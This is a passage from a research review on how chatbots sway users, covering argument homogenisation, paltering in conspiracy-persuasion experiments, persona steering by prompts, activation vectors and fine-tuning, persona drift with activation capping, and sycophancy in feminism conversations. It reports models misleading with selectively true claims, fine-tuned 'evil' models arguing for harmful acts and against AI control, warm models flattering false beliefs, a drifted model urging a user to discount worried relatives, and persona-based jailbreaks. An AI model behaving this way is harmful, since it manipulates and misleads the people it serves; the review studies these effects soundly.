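### A narrower set of arguments

A model can treat two sides evenly and still give only the most familiar arguments for each. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by people and by models on the same questions. The human essays included 1,039 short pieces from 195 debates in the *New York Times*. The models were five from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and MiniMax families.

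Another model extracted the main argument of each essay and judged whether pairs of arguments were substantially the same. Two of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with the model in 93% of cases. The comparison then rests on

unique rate = arguments with no close match in the group / all arguments in the group,

with an adjustment for groups of different sizes. The unique rate was 65.3% for people and 3.4% for the models.

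One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models produced arguments that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop anxiously pursuing sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same. Others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences in what counts as clean, or the futility of trying to control a messy life.

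Part of the gap comes from how the comparison was set up. Newspaper editors invited the human writers and presumably wanted them to disagree, so nine randomly chosen people would probably repeat each other more. Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several answers to one representative argument, which removes a model's occasional unusual answers. But the models also converged in their supporting points. Among essays with the same main argument, 41.0% of the human supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'. People's points were more concrete and specific to the topic, while the models' were more general and hedged.

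Asking for variety helped somewhat. When prompted to make its essays as different as possible, a typical model covered about half of the distinct human arguments, and all five models together covered 73.9%. Together, they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that a single writer had made.

This narrowing need not favour either side, although the models supported the proposition slightly more often than people did (56.1% compared with 49.7%). It can still mislead users. Someone who distrusts one chatbot's advice and asks a second may take their agreement as confirmation, when both have produced the most common argument. The accountant could ask five chatbots about the start-up and still miss a consideration that an old colleague would have raised.

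Relaying text through a chain of models can have a similar effect. Ghafouri and Ferrara found that when a text contained several competing viewpoints, strong arguments remained and weaker but valid ones disappeared. This can keep readers from weighing an argument that matters to them, even if an editor might consider the same cuts good judgement.

### How far true statements can mislead

The clearest evidence that a model can mislead people with mostly true statements comes from an experiment on conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The participants rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, discussed it for several minutes with a model told to argue either for or against it, and then rated their belief again.

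In one study of 814 people, the standard GPT-4o was allowed to invent evidence, and belief in a theory rose by 11.9 points on average when the model argued for it. In a later study of 818 people, the same model was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief rose by 4.6 points. Arguing against the theories worked about as well as in the first study.

Much of the drop came from conversations in which the truthful model did not do as instructed. In 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. The average rise in the remaining 85.2% was therefore roughly

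(4.55 + 0.148 × 14.4) / 0.852 ≈ 7.8 points.

Costello and colleagues report that truthful arguments kept 64% of the standard model's effect among the conversations where the model complied.

They think the model was paltering. It could stress suggestive facts, leave out context and place true claims side by side to imply something false, although it could not make up evidence. About nine in ten of the theories were false according to an automated fact-check, so participants who became more convinced were usually further from the truth. To suggest that the moon landing was faked, for example, a model could mention Cold War pressure, secret government programmes and missing original tapes, and let the reader infer a connection.

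The 64% cannot all be attributed to paltering, because the truthful model still made some false claims. The same fact-checking system rated 5.9% of its claims for the theories as false, down from 22.8% without the instruction. Belief still rose by about 5 points in the quarter of truthful conversations with the most accurate claims, which suggests that the remaining errors did not cause most of the increase. The model also probably refused most often when a theory had little true evidence behind it, so the remaining conversations may have involved theories that were easier to argue for honestly. The researchers recruited the two groups separately and did not register the analysis of the truthful study in advance.

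Newer models offer a rough check on whether falsehood is what persuades. In a further study, Costello and colleagues again allowed the models to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 40.7% of its claims were false. The figures were 20.9 points and 82.1% for Grok 4, and 16.1 points and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. The model with the fewest falsehoods had the largest effect. Three models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question, but the result fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a model told to fabricate was no more persuasive than one that was not. (GPT-5.2 mostly declined to promote the theories at all.)

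These models had instructions to persuade, so the 64% figure can't be used to predict what happens when a user simply asks a chatbot about the moon landing. It does show that a rule against false statements would still allow a good deal of misleading persuasion. Such persuasion is also harder to correct when each claim is true, because a fact-checker has nothing to rebut and must supply the missing context instead. By contrast, after the standard GPT-4o had argued for a theory, a second conversation that rebutted its false claims reduced belief in the theory to below its original level.

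### Readers and writers

Fewer studies examine selective emphasis when the model has not been told to persuade. The history summaries described earlier come closest to everyday use, since they shifted readers' opinions even though the question was neutral and the information accurate. Giannouris and colleagues also cite Alessa and colleagues (2025), who found that summaries by language models can change a text's sentiment, give extra weight to whatever comes first, and alter people's decisions.

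Ghafouri and Ferrara had people read either original texts or versions that had passed through their chains of 100 models. Readers of the processed versions rated them as more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts and saw less balance between viewpoints. Few real texts pass through 100 models, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about a single summary. The result is still worrying, because readers seem to trust a text more after it has lost the details they would need to question it.

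Bruinsma and colleagues cite studies by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) and Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) as evidence that biased suggestions can also shift the attitudes of people who write with a model's help, sometimes without their noticing. A writer who accepts a suggestion puts the argument under her own name, and may find it harder to recognise as someone else's than an argument she has only read. How much this matters in ordinary use depends on how slanted ordinary suggestions are, which the Swedish results suggest varies by issue.

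## Steering a model into a persona

The chatbot that advised the accountant had a friendly default persona, which came from the developer's post-training, as it normally does when people use a chatbot without special instructions. An operator could replace it with a brisk financial adviser or a gossipy old friend. A persona is a manner of speaking and is separate from the model's stance, which is the position it defends, so either character might favour or oppose the start-up.

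*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026) points out that a chatbot cannot have a personality, only wording that people may interpret as one. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) explains how one model can produce many characters. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a huge variety of text, so it can play a character by predicting what that character might say. Post-training then teaches it to play one in particular, a helpful AI assistant.

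### Three ways to induce a persona

The easiest way to change a model's persona is with a prompt, such as "You are a cheerful travel agent who loves a bargain." The weights stay the same, so the model is still off-the-shelf. Any operator can do this, and so can a user in the chat. But Li and colleagues, cited by Lu and colleagues, found that models follow a persona from a system prompt less faithfully after a few turns, because their attention to the prompt weakens as the conversation goes on.

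Activation steering changes the values a model computes internally as it writes, without changing its weights. A steered model is not off-the-shelf, because it no longer runs as its developer supplied it. Outsiders can steer only open-weight models this way, because the method requires access to the model's internals.

Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the character speaking. The new weights then produce the character in every conversation, without a prompt. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares all three methods on 50 behaviours, including personality traits, character types and imitations of public figures. A finding about one method may not hold for the others, so an experiment on fine-tuned models may be a poor guide to a companion app that only adds a system prompt.

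### How a persona vector works

A model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called its activation. In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in these activations that correspond to traits. Researchers make a persona vector by comparing two sets of answers.

Researchers start with two system prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it. For a planning persona, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses "Respond like a strategic planner." and "Do not plan or outline." The model answers questions under each prompt. Some answers won't follow the prompt, so researchers may filter them out. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) uses another model to rate each answer for altruism from 0 to 100. It keeps only the pairs in which the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least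 50 and the other scored below 50.

The researchers then average the activations over each answer and over each set of answers, and subtract:

*v* = (mean activation on answers that show the trait) − (mean activation on answers that don't)

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with two. Suppose that two cheerful answers have activations of (3, 1) and (5, 3), and two flat answers have (1, 2) and (1, 0). The cheerful average is (4, 2) and the flat average is (1, 1), so the vector for cheerfulness is

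*v* = (4, 2) − (1, 1) = (3, 1).

To apply it, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the model's current activation, *h*, as Cheng and colleagues did to change models' assumptions about users:

*h* becomes *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength. If *h* is (2, 2) and α is 0.5, the new activation is

(2, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 1) = (3.5, 2.5),

which is closer to the cheerful average. If α is −0.5, the result is (0.5, 1.5), closer to the flat one.

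A persona vector can also measure a trait without changing anything. The projection of *h* onto *v* is the distance that *h* lies along the vector's direction:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / |*v*| = (2 × 3 + 2 × 1) / √10 ≈ 2.5

The flat average projects to about 1.3 and the cheerful average to about 4.4, so this model is currently a little nearer the flat end. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how developers could monitor a model's character this way and use a negative α to suppress a trait that fine-tuning had introduced by accident.

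Researchers have to find a suitable α by trial, because a very small one may have no noticeable effect and a very large one can spoil the text. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) tries six strengths from 0 to 2.5 for each of 53 traits. The vector also captures any other difference between the two sets of answers. If the cheerful answers happened to be shorter, adding the vector would probably shorten the model's replies.

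### Whether personas lead to more attempts

The claim that a persona makes a model more persuasive could mean that the model tries to persuade more often, uses different techniques, or changes people's minds more when it tries.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested whether steering a model makes it try to persuade users more often. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and adapted a benchmark that Kowal and colleagues had built to test models instructed to persuade. The benchmark has 600 claims on six topics. A simulated user first expresses doubt about a claim, and an LLM judge then decides whether the model tried to persuade the user that the claim is true.

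The original system prompt instructs the model to persuade the user "as if your life depends on it". Chang and colleagues removed all such instructions. They instead asked the model to consider the statement, told it that a person would give their view of it, and asked for a response. Any persuasion in the reply is therefore spontaneous, although the prompt gives the model a particular claim to consider, which most everyday questions don't.

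The table shows the percentage of first replies that argued for the claim, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning.

| Topic | Unmodified model | After "evil" training | After training on benign arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91 | 6 | 93 |
| Harmless opinions | 59 | 29 | 72 |
| Conspiracy theories | 23 | 70 | 59 |
| Controversial issues | 78 | 30 | 77 |
| Undermining control, such as freeing AI from legal limits | 25 | 59 | 33 |
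| Plainly harmful acts | 0 | 82 | 4 |

Only the unmodified model is off the shelf. Its 91% for harmless facts presumably means that it usually corrected users who doubted something true. It never argued for a plainly harmful act such as kidnapping. The 78% for controversial issues is harder to interpret, because Chang and colleagues describe this model's replies as typically balanced. When a simulated user opposed a total ban on abortion, for example, the model gave points on both sides. If a user had just rejected a claim, the judge may have counted any point in its favour as persuasion, and nobody compared the judge's labels with human ones.

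Chang and colleagues first tried activation steering. They made persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). They made a fourth vector, for persuasion, from 36 pairs of benchmark replies, each pairing a reply that contained a persuasion attempt with one that didn't. They added the vectors at single layers and then at all layers. When steering all layers, they added to each layer only the difference between its own vector and the previous layer's, which keeps the steering from accumulating across layers.

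None of the four vectors consistently changed how often the models attempted to persuade. The models steered towards the three personas showed the intended character, but made slightly fewer attempts on most topics. With steering at a single layer, the hallucinating persona raised attempts on conspiracy theories from 24% to 28%. If the 600 claims divide evenly among the topics, that increase is four replies in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Steering at all layers slightly increased attempts on harmless facts and conspiracy theories for most personas, and reduced them on some other topics.

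The persuasion vector's failure is the most surprising, since the vector came from the benchmark's own replies. Perhaps 36 pairs are too few, or no single direction corresponds to arguing for a claim. The scoring could also hide an effect, because it counts only attempts to persuade the user towards the claim. A model that argues passionately against a conspiracy theory gets the same score as one that doesn't argue at all. Because the user always starts out doubtful, a sycophantic model that agrees with the doubt will appear less persuasive.

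Fine-tuning had a much larger effect. To produce the evil persona, Chang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Chen and colleagues' examples of stereotypically harmful answers. Persuasion attempts rose from 0% to 82% on plainly harmful acts and from 23% to 70% on conspiracy theories, but fell from 91% to 6% on harmless facts. The model may have been trying to convince people of falsehoods, as the researchers infer from that fall, but it would have scored just as low if it had simply agreed with the user's doubts. The scoring counted attempts in only one direction, which may also explain the fall on controversial issues, as the researchers suggest.

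The researchers trained the other version on persuasive arguments about topics that don't sharply divide people. They took the arguments from a dataset that Durmus and colleagues published in 2024 and removed 280 deceptive ones, leaving 1,014. Persuasion attempts on conspiracy claims still rose from 23% to 59%, and attempts on harmless opinions rose too. When a simulated user said that fresh juice tasted no better than bottled, the unmodified model called this "a thoughtful perspective" and gave points for both, while the fine-tuned model called the taste of fresh juice "simply unparalleled".

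This second kind of training taught the model a habit of arguing rather than a character. Each example presented a claim as the user's message and an argument as the reply, so the model may have learned to argue for whatever claim it sees. Because the benchmark's system prompt always contains a claim and ordinary questions often don't, the habit might appear less often in everyday use than the 59% suggests. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a shopping assistant on honest sales arguments has good reason to check whether it now argues for other claims too.

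All of these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters, and a bigger model with more safety training might respond quite differently. Chang and colleagues reported no statistical tests, though chance is unlikely to explain the largest changes. They also didn't test personas induced by a prompt, the most relevant method for off-the-shelf models, so it remains an open question whether a prompted persona makes a model try to persuade more often.

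### How a persona changes the techniques

The evidence is clearer that personas change how a model persuades. In Pauli and colleagues' experiment, for example, paraphrasing usually reduced persuasive language, but increased it when the model was prompted to write as a tabloid journalist.

Genç and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to play eight personas, all named Alex, that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. The personas covered every combination of optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and rational or emotional. The prompts controlled content as well as tone. Pessimistic personas had to focus on loss and death and never mention hope, while optimistic ones told success stories. Rational personas used statistics, and emotional ones used personal stories.

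The researchers checked 800 sample replies with software that counts words in psychological categories. The optimistic agents used more positive words, the rational ones used more numbers, and the emotional ones used more words about feelings. The prompts for authority worked less well, and the only clear difference was that submissive agents used "I" and "me" more often.

In a separate test, 193 people talked with the agents and tried to identify their traits. They were right 89% of the time about optimism or pessimism, 74% about reasoning style and 59% about authority. When an agent was both optimistic and submissive, fewer than a quarter of people recognised it as submissive, perhaps because cheerful people sound confident. An operator who writes a persona into a prompt can't assume that users will perceive it as intended.

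Changing a model's manner can also change the substance of its answers. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warmer. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's text leads users to infer good intentions. The training set had 3,667 pairs of messages from 1,617 real conversations, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025). The researchers had each chatbot reply rewritten with more empathy and validation, more informal language and more words such as "we", with instructions to keep the facts the same.

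They then tested the original and warm models on medical questions, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and the gap depended on what else the user wrote.

| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
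| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The finding has been reported with different figures. The abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 percentage points in the error rate, which is higher than the overall average. The 60% in The Indian Express's *‘Warmer’ AI models are 60% more likely to generate errors* is a relative increase, so a model that got 10% of answers wrong before would now get about 16% wrong.

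In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), a user asks whether the moon landings were real. The original model answers yes and calls the evidence overwhelming. The warm model answers that it is important to acknowledge "lots of differing opinions" and that some people have doubts. Some people do doubt the landings, but putting their doubts next to the evidence as though the question were open is misleading selective emphasis. Sycophancy doesn't fully explain the answer, because the user hadn't stated a belief for the model to agree with.

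Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for one small model that got worse on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models were about as accurate as the originals or better, so fine-tuning in general was not the cause. The warm and cold replies may have differed in ways other than tone, such as how readily they contradicted the user.

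Ordinary system prompts can have a similar effect. When the researchers put the warmth instructions in a system prompt for three of the models, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than after fine-tuning. But when the user stated a false belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama. The prompting results are better evidence about off-the-shelf models than the main experiment, because the weights stayed the same.

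It is less clear whether warmth also makes models less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates. But Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, report that warmth training made models easier to jailbreak. They suspect that how developers construct the training data may be partly responsible. They propose adding examples in which a disagreeable user receives a warm, calming reply, which might teach a model to be kind without giving in to the user.

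### What personas do to listeners

Ibrahim and colleagues scored models' answers and did not measure anyone's beliefs. A warm model that confirms a false belief may well strengthen that belief, but Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels suggest that its agreement would matter more than its warm style.

Genç and colleagues tested whether personas change people's choices. They had 360 people in the EU and the UK talk for three minutes with one of eight charity agents, each with a different persona, and then decide how much of a virtual €10 to give to the agent's charity. The amounts did not differ significantly between the personas (p = 0.07), and the effect was small.

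People gave slightly more after talking to pessimistic agents than to optimistic ones, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05) and explained only about 1% of the variation in donations. An earlier experiment by Genç and colleagues did not find an advantage for pessimism. Neither authority nor reasoning style had a significant effect on donations.

The personas did change how people felt about the agent. People considered the rational agents more competent than the emotional ones, and the pessimistic agents less trustworthy and less competent than the optimistic ones. Pessimistic agents also left people in a worse mood. Genç and colleagues suggest that some people may have donated to relieve it, but didn't test this.

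Across all participants, those who trusted the agent more also gave more. A one-point increase in trust went with an extra €0.97, and a one-point increase in perceived competence with an extra €0.92. It is tempting to conclude that a persona can raise donations by earning trust. But pessimism lowered trust by 0.22 points and perceived competence by 0.37, so if these associations were causal, it should have changed donations through trust and competence by about

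(−0.22 × 0.97) + (−0.37 × 0.92) ≈ −€0.55.

Donations to the pessimistic agents were slightly higher, even though people trusted them less. Either something else outweighed the loss of trust, or trust was not causing people to give. For example, people who already liked the charity may have both trusted its agent and given more. This is another reason to doubt that making a chatbot more likeable will make it more influential.

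The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect on donations, so the experiment could easily have missed a small one. Replies also had to stay under 50 words, which left little room for a persona to develop or for the dense facts that worked best in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Every agent had instructions to persuade, and the experiment had no neutral agent or group without a conversation, so the results show how the personas compared with each other but not how much any of them raised donations.

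Another limitation is that all eight agents ran on GPT-4o, which, according to the Indian Express, OpenAI retired from the ChatGPT app in February 2026. Newer models may keep up a character more convincingly. People who talk to the same character every day may also respond differently from people who talk to it for three minutes.

### How a conversation can change the persona

Users can also move a model away from its default persona, sometimes without meaning to. Lu and colleagues studied this in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They began with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle. For each role, each model answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers. They kept the answers in which the model played the role and averaged the model's activations over them to get a vector for that role.

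They then looked for the directions along which the role vectors varied most. In all three models, the main direction ran from theatrical or fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to professional ones, such as evaluators and consultants. The default assistant was close to the professional end. To measure closeness to the default more directly, they defined the Assistant Axis:

Assistant Axis = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the vectors for fully adopted roles)

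A high projection onto this axis means a model is close to its default character. Steering a model away from the assistant end of the axis made it more likely to adopt another identity. Given a prompt that described it as an economist and a question about where it came from, the unmodified Qwen answered that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered version claimed to have been born in São Paulo. With stronger steering, some models wrote in a mystical, poetic style.

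Part of this axis seems to exist before post-training. When Lu and colleagues took models without post-training and steered them towards the assistant end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The default persona may therefore draw on human helpers in the training text, and this could be one source of the encouragement in everyday answers about mental health.

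To study drift, the researchers had three other models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models had no system prompt. They stayed close to their default persona when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

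Some kinds of message were particularly likely to move a model away from its default:

- demands that it reflect on its own nature or describe its experiences
- requests to write in a specific voice
- disclosures of emotional vulnerability

Practical questions, technical questions and requests for edits kept the model close to its default persona. The accountant's question combines a practical decision with personal worry, so it is hard to predict whether the model would stay close to that persona.

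The content of the user's latest message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The persona therefore seems to depend more on the user's latest message than on the model's previous position. The apparent gradual drift may partly reflect users' messages becoming more intimate or insistent as the conversation continues.

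So a user can also bring the model back out of a persona. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of inside information, and it gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, Qwen had returned to its usual range on the axis, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated trials.

Across many roles, models further from the default assistant persona were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.5. Distance isn't harmful in itself, and the character also matters. Models playing an angel and a demon were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

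One case study connects drift to expressed trust. A user discussing AI consciousness with Qwen kept insisting that the model was more than a pattern matcher, and later mentioned that relatives were worried. Qwen had hedged at first, but by then it had drifted far from its default. It told the user, "You're not losing touch with reality", called them "a pioneer of the new kind of mind", and said that a concerned relative could not see what the user saw. In effect, the model credited the user with exceptional insight and gave that as a reason to discount the relative's judgement. Nobody had asked it to persuade, although the user was clearly pressing for agreement.

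In each case study, a person or another model imitated behaviour that might cause trouble, so these conversations show what can happen but not how often. Sharma and colleagues' ratings of real conversations on Claude.ai suggest that comparably severe cases are rare there. None of the three models was a frontier model, and each either lacked reasoning training or had reasoning switched off. Lu and colleagues did not count persuasion attempts, so it is unclear whether drift generally increases them. Chang and colleagues' steering results are a reason not to assume it does, because their models changed character without arguing for claims more often.

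Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit drift, which they call activation capping. It leaves a model alone while its projection onto the axis is above a chosen minimum, τ, and pushes it back up to τ when it falls below. If *v* is the axis, scaled to a length of 1, the rule is

*h* becomes *h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − τ, 0).

Suppose an activation has only two numbers, *v* is (1, 0) and τ is 3. An activation of (4, 2) has a projection of 4, which is above τ, so it stays the same. An activation of (1, 2) has a projection of 1, so the rule adds 2 along the axis and gives (3, 2). The second number, which stands for everything unrelated to the axis, doesn't change.

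Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversation about consciousness with capping, Qwen still discussed the subject but hedged and nudged the user towards healthier behaviour.

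## How the behaviours combine in one conversation

In everyday use, people encounter expressed trust, selective emphasis and a persona together, as the accountant did in one short reply. If she had written back, her answer would also have affected what the chatbot wrote next. Two experiments measured participants' opinions before and after longer conversations with GPT-4o, without instructing the model to persuade anyone.

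### Ten minutes of talk about feminism

Frantzi and colleagues asked 616 people in the UK to rate feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far). Of these, 452 then spoke with GPT-4o for about ten minutes on average. The other 164, the control group, recorded a short statement of their own views. Everyone then answered the question again.

The system prompt gave the model the topic and told it to keep its replies short and the conversation going. One version got no further instructions. The other two also got a position to maintain "if tenable", either that feminism had not gone far enough or that it had gone too far. The researchers assigned people to the versions at random, so the model might agree or disagree with the person it was talking to. All three versions used the same voice, with the speech software's default cheerful, positive tone.

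For someone who started at the midpoint of the scale, the "not far enough" model lowered the final rating by 0.96 points compared with the control group, and the "too far" model raised it by 0.38. The model with no assigned stance lowered it by 0.37 points (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.66).

That last figure is a persuasive effect that nobody requested, since no one had asked for persuasion or chosen a side. Sycophancy alone would not produce it. A model that only echoed its users would push people who thought feminism had gone too far in one direction and everyone else in the other. The estimated effect of the model with no stance follows a different pattern:

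effect = −0.37 − 0.12 × (starting rating − 5)

The table applies this formula, and the equivalent ones for the other two versions, to three starting points.

| Starting rating | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ≈ 0.0 | ≈ −0.2 | ≈ +0.6 |
| 5 | −0.37 | −0.96 | +0.38 |
| 8 | ≈ −0.7 | ≈ −1.7 | ≈ +0.2 |

The model with no stance hardly affected people who already thought feminism had further to go, but it moved those who thought it had gone too far. This brought the two groups closer together, as the baseline chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment on decisions. The pattern is less certain than the average effect, because it was no longer significant in an analysis that accounted for people at the ends of the scale having little room to move. The effect of the "too far" model did not depend significantly on people's initial views.

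The most likely explanation for the average shift is that GPT-4o has a default stance on feminism, much as Röttger and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini had one on gender-inclusive language. But the control group only made a brief recording, so some of the shift could come from discussing the subject for ten minutes with any conversation partner. People may also have given a more progressive answer because it seemed polite after such a conversation. Frantzi and colleagues say they can't fully separate their results from this kind of social pressure.

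The experiments on everyday decisions and history summaries, where nobody asked the models to persuade either, make a real effect more plausible. Frantzi and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Fisher and colleagues in which models with a partisan bias shifted opinions without being told to persuade.

### Holding a position

Converted to a 0-to-100 scale, the effect was nearly 10 points for the "not far enough" model and about 4 for the model with no stance. Hackenburg and colleagues measured effects of roughly 8 to 11 points under most of the instructions to persuade described earlier. The topics and methods differ too much for a close comparison, but a model that merely holds a position may be about as persuasive as one told to win people over.

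Frantzi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o persuaded best when its assigned stance matched its default. Measured against the control group, that is right. Measured against the model with no stance, however, the two instructions made similar differences:

"not far enough": −0.96 − (−0.37) = −0.59

"too far": 0.38 − (−0.37) = +0.75

Instructing the model to hold the "too far" position changed the outcome at least as much as instructing it to hold the opposite position. The model's default lean may add to the effect of one stance and subtract from the effect of the other, in which case the smaller effect of the "too far" model doesn't show that its arguments were less persuasive.

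The conversations did differ, though. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the LLM judge, labelled all 452 transcripts for six techniques. Two of them, validation and reframing, each appeared in at least 94% of conversations under every version. Validation combines agreement with praise, and reframing changes the meaning or apparent cause of what the user has said. Suppose a man complains that his brother "can't say anything at work any more", and the model answers that he has raised an important point about how workplaces adapt to new norms. The reply praises him and turns his complaint into a neutral topic without contradicting him.

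The table shows where the versions differed most. Hedging means using soft, cautious language to make a point, and pivoting means avoiding an argument by moving to a related subject. (The published odds ratios show which of the two lower figures for each belongs to which version.)

| Share of conversations with | No stance | "Not far enough" | "Too far" |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence or examples | 73% | 98% | 88% |
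| Hedging | 56% | 66% | 89% |
| Pivoting | 27% | 21% | 55% |
| An answer to the user's initial reasons | 74.4% | 84.8% | 51.8% |

The last row combines users who agreed with the model and users who disagreed, although the results for the two groups differed greatly. The "too far" model addressed the reasons of 91.7% of the people who agreed with it, but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. For the "not far enough" model, the figures were 95.0% and 82.7%. If a woman had told the "too far" model that feminism still mattered because of unequal pay, the model would probably have discussed something other than pay.

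This is selective emphasis across a whole conversation, because the model left out the arguments that were hardest for its side to answer. Frantzi and colleagues point out that widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarce, so GPT-4o may have had fewer good answers. The "too far" model ignored most of the reasons given by people who disagreed with it, but this didn't obviously protect them from persuasion, since its estimated effect was no smaller on them than on others.

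The judge may have overstated the evasion. One researcher who checked 19 transcripts thought the model had addressed the user's reasons in all of them, while the judge had marked three as failing to do so. The gap between 91.7% and 24.5% is too big to dismiss on those grounds, but a more generous reader might find a smaller one.

Frantzi and colleagues also report that validation, evidence and reframing tended to occur together under the "not far enough" stance, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.66. They take this as a sign of well-integrated argument. But nearly all of the 151 conversations with that model contained all three techniques, so the correlations depend on the few that didn't. If three conversations lacked evidence, three lacked reframing and two of those lacked both, the correlation would be

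(147 × 2 − 1 × 1) / (3 × 148) ≈ 0.66,

which matches the published figure. Two unusual conversations could therefore account for it.

### Argument and management

Frantzi and colleagues distinguish what a model argues (its position, reasons and evidence) from how it keeps the conversation pleasant through praise, softening, questions and changes of subject. They call these the semantic and pragmatic dimensions, terms from linguistics for what words mean and what speakers use them to do.

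A model's stance is part of the argument, while expressed trust and most of a persona are part of management. Selective emphasis can be part of either or both. For example, when a model moves away from an awkward reason, it drops an argument and also avoids disagreeing with the user.

The prompts specified only which position GPT-4o should argue, but the way it managed the conversation changed too. It hedged and changed the subject more when it argued the "too far" position, which it seemed least able to defend. People still rated the "too far" model about as persuasive as the others, although they felt 1.07 points less aligned with it than with the model that had no stance, on a scale from 0 to 10, and came away with feelings that were 0.76 points less positive. Frantzi and colleagues use the term "conversational poker face" to describe how a model can keep up the same rapport while its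 arguments get weaker.

Many users seem not to have noticed when the model opposed their view. Of the 452 people who talked to it, 63% said it had supported their view and only 18% said it had opposed it, even though the researchers had assigned the model's stances without regard to people's opinions.

### Did the sycophancy persuade anyone?

The judge called a conversation sycophantic if it found at least two signs from a list that included five or more instances of validation, challenges that the model softened or dropped, and frequent pivoting. A model could meet this standard while disagreeing with the user. The judge found sycophancy in 98.2% of conversations with no assigned stance, 87.4% of those with the assigned stance "not far enough" and 86.9% of those with "too far".

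People whose conversations were sycophantic felt more aligned with the model (by 2.65 points out of 10), felt more positive afterwards (by 1.90) and found the model more persuasive (by 1.70). But sycophancy did not predict how far their opinions moved (an estimated difference of −0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25).

Frantzi and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that sycophancy is a main tool of persuasion. The evidence is too weak for that. Only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and only three of those were with the model that had no stance. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly

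−0.05 − 1.96 × 0.25 = −0.54 to −0.05 + 1.96 × 0.25 = 0.44.

The interval includes effects larger than the 0.37-point difference between the model with no stance and the control group. Sycophancy could therefore have as large an effect as having the conversation, and this analysis might still not have detected it.

The estimate also measures only whether sycophancy moves everyone towards the same end of the scale. Sycophancy should mostly harden the views people already have, which is the effect that worries people. In a separate estimate of hardening, sycophantic conversations went with slightly less extreme final opinions, by 0.13 points for each point between a person's starting rating and the midpoint (p = 0.15). Taken at face value, this makes strong hardening unlikely.

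Both estimates could be misleading, because the researchers observed sycophancy and did not assign it. People who argue back forcefully may get more hedged and evasive replies, which count as sycophancy, and may also rarely change their minds. That would make sycophancy look less persuasive than it is. The links between sycophancy and people's feelings have a related weakness, because the judge looked for conversations that left the user's position comfortably unchallenged, and people naturally feel more aligned with a model that doesn't challenge them.

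The evidence is clearer that a model can be sycophantic and still move people away from their original view. The model was sycophantic in almost every conversation, yet two of its three versions left people who thought feminism had gone too far less sure of that view. Because so few people talked to a model that wasn't sycophantic, nobody knows whether the praise made the opposing arguments easier to accept.

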